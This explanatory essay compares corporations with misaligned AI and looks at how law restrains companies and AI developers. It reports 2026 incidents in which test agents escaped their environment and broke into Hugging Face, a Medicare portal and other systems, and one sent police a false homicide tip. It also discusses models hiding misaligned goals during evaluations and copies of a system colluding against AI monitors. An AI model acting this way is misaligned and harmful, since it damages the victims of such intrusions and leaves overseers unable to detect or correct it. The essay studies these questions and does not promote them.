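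Better engines, navigation and flight simulators also reduced deaths, and airlines had a commercial reason to buy them because passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe. But technology alone cannot explain the large differences between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest, although airlines in both fly many of the same aircraft models. Weak oversight probably accounts for part of this gap, along with poorer airports and less training.

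### Comparing successes and failures

Six conditions could explain why law worked in these cases. The table uses them to compare these cases with three failures, and some entries are matters of judgement. Leaded gasoline is listed as a failure only for the years before 1970, because the later fall in blood lead was a success.

| Condition | Ozone | Airlines | California workplaces | Tobacco | Leaded gasoline | PFOA |
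|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could measure the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, of large aircraft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A substitute or remedy existed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few for addicted smokers | Yes, but costlier | Yes |
| Officials checked before harm | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feedback came quickly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
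| Some regulated companies gained | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |

Law has both succeeded and failed in industries with few producers. A handful of companies is easier to monitor, but it can also organise more easily against a rule, as the cigarette companies did. An affordable alternative is not enough to prevent harm either, since DuPont still released PFOA when it could have incinerated it at an affordable cost.

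Early checks and quick feedback look more important, because both were present in aviation and the California inspections and missing from all three failures. The ozone treaty worked without them, perhaps because the harm could be measured from anywhere and the largest producer could profit from the change. Outsiders did the measuring in all three successes, but tobacco shows that this is not enough. Researchers had measured the harm of smoking by the 1950s, but most of the fall in smoking came much later.

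Six cases are too few to show which conditions matter. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and these cases cover at most six. The cases are also well known and were chosen after their outcomes were clear.

### Cases that break the pattern

The regulation of car exhaust shows that law can succeed without a ready substitute or the industry's support. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years. Catalyst makers gained from the rule, but the carmakers fought it, objecting that they had no technology that could meet it. They won several delays, but catalytic converters appeared in 1975 models and new cars met both limits by 1981. CFC substitutes also became widely available only after governments had made it clear that there would be demand for them. Law can therefore lead companies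 to develop substitutes, so a company's claim that it has no alternative is weak evidence that none is possible.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the opposite case, since nearly all the favourable conditions were present and two of the planes still crashed. The FAA had to approve the aircraft before it flew, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the flight-control system involved in both crashes. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had already done so.

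## Are corporations already misaligned superintelligences?

Some writers describe corporations as already being misaligned superintelligences, because large companies have abilities that no individual has and sometimes use them in ways that harm the public. Boeing, for example, can design an airliner that no single engineer could. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. It would be misaligned if its goals conflicted with those of the people it affects.

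The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips runs a factory. It takes over the world's resources and eventually treats people as an obstacle, although nobody gave it a wish to hurt them.

### The claim

Science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses a similar story, about an AI that destroys civilization to grow strawberries, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). He notes that the AIs in such stories never stop to ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He calls this ability insight and argues that corporations lack it too. Their managers may have it as individuals, but markets don't reward them for using it.

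In *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a December 2017 talk, Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He applies instrumental convergence, the idea from AI theory that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A brewery and a life insurer sell different things, but both need revenue to survive. They usually get it by serving customers, but sometimes they try to change the law so that money reaches them anyway.

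Jeremy Lent made the most sweeping version of the claim in Common Dreams in 2017, writing that the corporation is "well on its way to devouring both humanity and the earth". He blames limited liability, which he says encouraged recklessness. He would grant corporate charters only to companies that adopt social and environmental goals alongside financial ones.

*The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) explains why executives and directors often fail to restrain their company. They receive stock options, so they profit when the share price rises. In AI terms, they share a reward function with the company they are supposed to govern. A reward function is the measure of success that an AI system learns to increase during training.

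People who accept the comparison disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and that fear of AI is a distraction. Others expect AI to be no worse than the corporations we already manage. O'Reilly looks to corporate governance for lessons about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. All three conclusions depend on how closely a corporation resembles a superintelligence.

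### How capable corporations are

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay from an online reference work on AI alignment, compares the two property by property.

| Property | Corporation | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that many people can share | Far better than any individual | Superhuman |
| Tasks that need a single mind | About as good as its best member | Superhuman |
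| Speed of thought | Human | Much faster |
| Self-improvement | Cannot redesign its members' brains | Can rewrite its own algorithms |
| Strategic skill | Often below that of its smartest employee | Could use tactics no human has imagined |
| Unity of purpose | Partial | Complete, even among copies of itself |
| Dependence on people | Total | None |

Aircraft design suits a corporation because specialists can work separately on the engines, wings and electronics, but the board game Go can't be divided this way. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best players. The company could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not have played much better than that person, and so would have lost to the world champion. In chess, Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the rest of the world, but one game is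 slight evidence, and a company would probably organise its players better than a crowd does.

Even when a group can collect everyone's ideas and use the best one, each additional person helps less than the one before. Suppose the quality of people's proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten independent proposals will average about 131, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. A real company would do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and a manager might not recognise the best proposal.

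A corporation can escape this limit by building an AI. Chiang mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that became the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself, so its makers didn't have to be champions. Arbital's comparison therefore fits companies that rely on human thinking, but it fits less well as they hand more of that thinking to machines.

Adding people also does not speed up work whose steps must be done in order. A company with 1,000 lawyers can read 1,000 contracts in the time one lawyer needs to read one. But if five managers must approve a decision in turn and each takes a day, the decision takes five days however many people the company employs.

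Companies can still move faster than the law. Stross points out that the European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track visitors. Uber had operated for eight years before Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service. The people in these companies think no faster than the officials who regulate them, so officials would have even less time to respond to a much faster AI.

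A company can train, replace or reorganise its staff, but it still relies on their brains for most of its thinking. Arbital adds that few companies try simple improvements such as prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions like whether a product will be ready on time. A superintelligence might improve its own algorithms, then use the better ones to improve itself further. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later argued that such an "intelligence explosion" looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. If Chiang is right, an AI would have less of an advantage over a corporation, but it could still think faster and copy itself.

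The most important difference for law is probably that a corporation depends on people who have their own interests. Arbital gives the example of a company that would benefit from the assassination of a rival's chief executive. The company would receive much of the benefit, while the employees who arranged the killing would risk prison. Employees can also report what they see, as some did in the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied.

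This restraint is strongest when the company's plans would hurt its own people. Arbital observes that even a tobacco company's staff might object to being turned into paperclips. They have less reason to object when strangers bear the harm. Volkswagen's defeat device, for example, stayed in use for most of a decade, though engineers who worked on its software could have reported it. Having human members therefore makes a corporation unlikely to deliberately cause human extinction, but does much less to stop it from polluting.

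Arbital's comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets real corporations against an imaginary AI with every advantage. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace notes that money, allies and evident trustworthiness help an agent gain power, besides intelligence, and that AI systems may lack them. An AI could therefore think much better than any company and still start with less power.

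### Whether corporations have goals

A corporation can be misaligned only if it has goals, or at least behaves as if it had them. One view is that only its managers, owners and employees have goals, and that "the company wants profit" is shorthand for what they do. That view does not easily explain cases in which a group reaches a decision that most of its members oppose.

Suppose three directors agree that their company should stop releasing a chemical if it is toxic and reaches drinking water, but they disagree about the facts.

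| | Is it toxic? | Does it reach drinking water? | Should the company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether to stop, the company carries on, even though a majority accepts each of the two facts that should make it stop. If they vote on the facts and then apply their rule, the company stops, even though two of the three think it should not. The outcome depends on the board's procedure as well as on what its members believe. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right.

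That argument supports calling a corporation an agent, but it doesn't show that a corporation consistently pursues a single goal. Arbital doubts that corporations do, because their members often want different things. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because he fears prosecution or is lazy. Stross, who defends the comparison, concedes that companies have several aims, including expansion and the wishes of whoever runs them.

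The record of corporate misconduct is mixed on this question. DuPont chose to keep using PFOA without an incinerator, which is roughly what a profit maximizer would have done. But accounting fraud seems to serve managers at the owners' expense.

A company can therefore be misaligned in two ways. Its managers may act against its owners, and the company may act against the public. Stock options are meant to fix the first problem, but O'Reilly's argument implies they can worsen the second. If a factory saves $1 million a year by dumping waste, a manager who owns 1% of the company gains $10,000 a year, while a manager on a fixed salary may gain nothing.

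Corporations are also less misaligned than a paperclip maximizer would be. A company needs customers, and most customers get something they want. Law can reduce the misalignment that remains. Stross himself credits regulation with making cars safer, and notes that seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. Such improvements are hard to reconcile with Lent's claim that corporations have taken over humanity.

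Lent does offer evidence that companies can adopt other goals. By 2017 more than 2,000 had obtained B Corp certification, which holds them to social and environmental standards. But companies that already behave responsibly are probably more likely to seek certification, so this number does not show that the standards changed how companies behave.

### AI companies as misaligned agents

In *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* (early 2024), Stephen Casper applied the comparison to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Researchers worry that an AI might seek power, hide its reasoning, deceive its overseers and resist correction. Casper argues that AI companies behave similarly when they compete for money and political influence, ask employees to sign non-disclosure agreements, and publish little that makes them look bad.

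Casper's most striking example concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people change its goals or switch it off. In November 2023 OpenAI's board voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the authority to do. Pressure from employees and investors soon got him reinstated, and the board's membership changed instead. Casper calls this institutional incorrigibility, regardless of whether the board was right about Altman.

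A Google DeepMind employee objected that many of these arguments would apply equally to individual AI safety researchers, who also have careers to protect and compete for influence. Casper replied that individuals have far less money and power. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once someone tries hard to increase it, so a slightly wrong goal does little damage when a weak agent pursues it but can do a lot when a powerful one does.

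Casper's reply justifies paying more attention to companies than to individual researchers. His OpenAI example fits the comparison between corporations and misaligned AI less well, because the resistance came from people who disagreed with the board, not from a single system protecting its goal. Employees who can overrule a board might also overrule a reckless chief executive, but a board trying to shut down a misaligned AI might get no such help from inside the system.

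### Which conclusions survive

If corporations show that powerful agents can pursue harmful goals, that is a reason to worry about other powerful agents too, including AI. It does not follow from the comparison that corporations are the real danger and AI is not. Scott Alexander made this point in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody would infer from this that the future will contain no fusion power.

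Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only used AI to illustrate it. This fairly describes most of the essay, and Chiang's concern about the power of large technology companies does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. But Chiang also argues that technologists fear a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. Even if that explained their belief, it would not show that the belief is false. Alexander adds that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up.

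Chiang argues more directly that a superintelligent AI ought to have the insight to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is a bad idea. His own account of corporations counts against this, because they employ people capable of insight and often carry on regardless. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose staff know that people value offline friendships, but which has little incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise understand what people value without any reason to pursue it.

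Grace gives the best argument for the view that AI may be no worse than what we already manage. She takes a common argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they are far more capable than individuals, so by the same reasoning they should take control of the future and ruin it. Most people do not expect this, so the original argument must be missing something.

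The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, are not clever enough, or lack unity of purpose. Grace accepts that such differences may matter, but says the argument about AI then has to include them. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Here the simple change is to add the premise that advanced AI will lack the limits that keep corporations manageable. That premise would need support beyond a thought experiment about paperclips.

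Grace's objection therefore weakens one argument for catastrophe but doesn't show that AI will be safe, and she still considers the risk a reasonable concern. The record of corporations is also less reassuring than it looks, because governments restrain them. A fair test of whether society can manage powerful organisations would have to include governments. Several have nuclear arsenals, which no company has, and some have killed millions of people.

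Treating corporations as a testing ground for alignment is the most defensible use of the comparison, because it works even if they are not superintelligent. Corporations and AI systems need only share the ability to pursue a badly chosen target, hide information and influence their overseers. O'Reilly concludes that AI developers should train systems to balance several goals instead of maximising one. He admits that adding environmental and social goals has had only limited effect on companies whose main goal remained profit, which suggests that an AI might also neglect goals that developers add as an afterthought.

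O'Reilly also says that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that own them. That is a different problem from the paperclip maximizer, which serves only its own objectives. A company could fully align an AI with its wishes and then use it to sell something harmful. Changing the company's goals would help with that problem but would not ensure that the AI adopts the new goals.

A method of oversight that fails with corporations would probably fail with a more capable agent, so studying corporations can expose a method's weaknesses. Success with corporations is weaker evidence that the method would work on AI. AI is easier to study in one respect, though, because researchers can train copies of the same system with different reward functions and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun Purdue's history with a different way of paying its executives.

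## AI developers under the same kinds of law

AI developers are corporations that agencies can inspect and victims can sue. The six steps from recognising a harm to changing a company's conduct therefore apply to them directly, whether or not corporations resemble superintelligences. By early December 2026, governments had reached the early steps far sooner than they did with PFOA or leaded gasoline, but no agency had announced a penalty over the year's main incidents.

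### Recognising the harm

Many of the lawsuits allege that chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have encouraged suicide, violence and delusions. Newer complaints also concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by writing and running code. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found a previously unknown flaw that let it leave the test environment and reach the internet, and the models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved.

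In a poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November's congressional elections.

Proving that a chatbot caused a particular death is harder than agreeing that chatbots can do harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots and 19% said they had used one for mental health advice. With use this common, many teenagers who harm themselves will have talked to a chatbot whether or not it contributed. Smokers had similar difficulty proving causation, but they had no record comparable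 to a chatbot transcript.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers of the most capable models must have outside experts test them, and must monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

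The Act may not reach the Hugging Face attack. It generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts therefore consider it inapplicable. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The official's reading has a practical advantage, because it would cover a developer whose model did a great deal of damage without ever being sold. But a court will look at what the legislature wrote, as the American court did when it refused to make the tobacco companies surrender their profits.

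The United States has no comparable federal statute, so the states have acted first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which can keep out unqualified auditors but will not remove the conflict of interest if developers still choose and pay them. The two companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but no court can enforce it.

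### Who influences the rules

The companies' best argument is that a developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, and fifty different reporting forms would cost money without making the model any safer. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumes would follow, so the estimate is weak evidence for overriding state laws.

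Critics reply that a national rule can also be used to avoid regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors said that a revised version would let more protective state laws stand. That would address the critics' objection, but developers would still face different rules in different states.

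The industry has lost some of these fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it. The industry did better in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

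A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). On Carpenter and Moss's strict test, Colorado is a better candidate for capture than Utah, because a company demonstrably acted to get rid of Colorado's law. The known pressure in Utah came from the White House, and showing capture there would require evidence that the industry was behind that pressure.

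People and companies in the AI industry are funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation could be sincere, or it could be an attempt to burden competitors, as Stigler would have suspected. The Utah bill shows how a legislature can limit that risk, since its heaviest duties applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year.

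There is still little research on regulatory capture in AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. Interviews can identify experts' concerns but can't establish that industry influence changed policy.

### Finding out what the agents did

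A government can enforce a reporting rule only if it learns about incidents. On 19 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public.

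Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The breach had gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI did not disclose it for at least another 29. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, mostly through weak passwords or unprotected access points. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches went back to April.

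| Breach | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 20 July | By 16 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | Around the end of September | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have found the intrusion before the developer did. In the Medicare case, Services Australia started investigating only because OpenAI emailed it. The companies deserve some credit for searching their logs, since they would have had nothing to disclose if they hadn't. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that his colleagues had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff, which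 he conceded was "not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of all breaches these are. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said it also believed that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Three breaches in 140,000 runs is about 21 per million, but that rate may not hold elsewhere, because most runs give a model less reason to attack anything than a hacking test does.

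*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to European leaders whose signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Chemours also reported its own discharges, but a regulator can check those reports by sampling the Ohio River. To check a developer's account of an agent's behaviour, a regulator would need the developer's logs, or evidence from victims who may not know they were harmed. The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, and if the reports are right, the logs will reveal less.

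### Sanctions so far

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring, and asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, and can test the model itself if the answers are inadequate. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

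A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. But if a shortcut in testing carried a one-in-three chance of that fine, the expected penalty would be $400 million, and reaching the market before a competitor could be worth more. Taking the model off the European market would be a much more serious threat, but the Commission has not yet used that power either.

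The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Eight states sued OpenAI that week, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

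Suing over deception helps the states because they do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It also limits what a victory would achieve, since a company could comply by making more modest claims about an unchanged product. Some of the states want more than modest claims. Arkansas, for example, has asked the court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards (TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*).

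OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. In suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that a chatbot isn't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In suits over a Canadian shooting, it denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

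The argument about factual information has some force, because a library isn't liable for what readers do with a chemistry textbook. It is weaker where a chatbot encouraged someone over weeks of conversation. The argument that a chatbot is not a product failed at an early stage of a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, when a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in May 2025. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

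No jury appears to have reached a verdict on harm from a chatbot. The nearest precedents come from social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression and suicidality, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included stronger protections for children, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. These cases came many years after teenagers took up social media, which supports the view in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* that litigation moves more slowly than a consumer technology spreads.

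### Paying for a catastrophe

The large developers could probably pay for the harms in the present lawsuits. None could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the judgment-proof model implies that they have too little reason to prevent one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts make developers pay for this risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have been far worse, its developer would owe punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, even if it had not acted maliciously. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay these damages.

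Suppose a flaw has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The flaw also has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. If courts add $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay an extra $1 billion a year and has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the flaw.

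The example also shows the idea's flaws. A penalty of $100 billion would bankrupt many companies, and it is 2,000 times the damage done. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, so the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million a year, less than half of one per cent of the risk. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The developer could fairly object to paying for a disaster that did not occur. Some catastrophes might also come without a smaller accident first.

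Insurance faces a legal obstacle as well as the shortage of past losses. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, though a legislature could change that rule. Weil's defenders can also argue that a rough estimate of the risk is better than the present one, which is in effect zero for any harm greater than the value of the company's assets.

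A more awkward problem is that his proposal punishes near misses, while aviation became safer partly because officials waived penalties for people who reported them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. A company that expected to owe billions for each discovery might search less thoroughly. Heavy damages would therefore have to come with a duty to report and an even heavier penalty for concealment. The penalty for concealment would work only if outsiders could inspect the logs.

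### Changes in conduct

Developers have changed some practices without waiting for a judgment. Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches and was reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The New South Wales notice, given within 48 hours, suggests that OpenAI was following the new notification practice. In August, OpenAI had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

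It is too early to say the harms have stopped. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the protections for teenagers did not work as intended. The New South Wales breach happened after OpenAI knew about the Medicare one. According to Engadget, Anthropic's models tried that month to get into government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

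## From companies to more capable AI systems

An AI developer can fear the law and still fail to control what it builds. Fines and lawsuits restrain AI agents only through the people who train and run them. It is a separate question whether law could restrain the agents themselves if they became more capable than any company. The corporate record suggests a pessimistic answer:

1. Law has contained companies only partly, and often late.
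2. It failed at points that a more capable actor could exploit further: detection, speed, influence and payment.
3. Some AI systems will be more capable at these points, with goals no closer to the public's.
4. Enforcers will not improve as much.
5. Law alone will therefore contain such systems less well than it contained companies.

The conclusion is about law alone, so it could be true even if engineers found a way to make AI safe. It also depends on whether enforcers or the actors they police improve faster. If each of the six steps from recognising a harm to changing conduct succeeds 80% of the time, all six succeed about 26% of the time. A more capable actor that cut the success rate of four steps to 60% would reduce the overall rate to 8%. But if better tools helped enforcers raise every step to 90%, the overall rate would be 53%.

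### How far the record supports the argument

Famous scandals can't show how often law fails. Aviation rules, the ozone treaty and California's random inspections all reduced harm, and nobody knows how many companies behaved well because they feared a penalty. The claim that law only partly contains companies survives this objection, because some of the evidence for it, such as Dyck and colleagues' estimate that two-thirds of accounting frauds stay hidden, doesn't come from individual scandals.

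Whether partial containment is good enough depends on how much damage a single failure can do. If law contains 99% of 1,000 dangerous factories, ten polluted rivers will need cleaning up. The same success rate with 1,000 AI systems that could each cause a catastrophe would leave ten uncontained, which could be intolerable.

The claim that law failed where a cleverer actor could go further is weaker, because many failures came from politics. The Public Health Service never continued the research on leaded gasoline that its own committee had urged, and Congress exempted tobacco from several health statutes. Being cleverer would have gained the companies little in these cases, because officials had already left them alone. But a government that tolerates a known danger for political reasons could tolerate a dangerous AI system too. Influence also takes money and allies, so an AI system without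 them would have to work through a company that had them, or be unusually persuasive.

Capable AI could also cause harm that no rule covers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. Many offences also require proof of intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software.

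### Testing, logs and shutdown

AI systems are easier to examine than companies in some ways. A developer can record everything an agent does, run copies of it through thousands of invented situations, and retrain it if it misbehaves, none of which was possible with DuPont's executives. Suppose an agent would break the law in one in 10,000 situations. A developer who ran 1,000 random tests would have only a 10% chance of discovering this, but could feasibly run 30,000, which would raise the chance to 95%.

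The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in use, but Volkswagen's cars behaved differently. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite experiments suggesting that AI models may hide misaligned goals during safety evaluations. If an agent can recognise a test, running more tests of the same kind won't help. Logs are harder to evade, but someone has to read them and understand what the agent was doing.

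Owners can also switch off an AI system without a trial or a court's approval. Salib and Goldstein class present systems as low-power, meaning that people can reliably control them however much the systems' interests conflict with human ones. The 2026 breaches complicate this, because an off switch helps little until somebody notices a reason to use it. A society that came to depend on an AI system might also hesitate to switch it off, just as prosecutors hesitated to seek HSBC's conviction partly because they feared for the financial system.

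The premise that AI systems will have goals no closer to ours is uncertain, but nobody can yet rule it out. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that current training methods often fail even in the most advanced models, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will do what its developer intends.

### Whether enforcers would fall behind

Regulators can use AI too. O'Keefe and colleagues describe proposals to have trusted AI systems monitor untrusted ones, since people without such help will eventually be unable to judge whether a capable system's actions are desirable. An AI monitor could read every log instead of the sample a human inspector can read. Enforcers are also more likely to catch an offender who repeats the offence. If each offence has a one-in-three chance of detection, an offender has only a 13% chance of getting through five undetected,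 though this is little help if the first offence is a catastrophe.

The monitor must itself be trustworthy, which brings back the original problem. AI systems could check one another, but only if they are really rivals. Salib and Goldstein observe that millions of copies of one system would act as a single decision-maker if they shared a goal and could coordinate. A regulator that used one copy to watch another might therefore have no independent check.

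Better tools also don't guarantee better enforcement. The SEC's enforcement actions fell by almost a quarter in the 2026 fiscal year, when capable AI was widely available. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. This is fair, but it is equally speculative to assume that enforcers must fall behind. That assumption is therefore the weakest premise of the pessimistic argument, and whether it holds depends partly on what governments buy and whom they hire.

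### Leaks, prison and survivable harm

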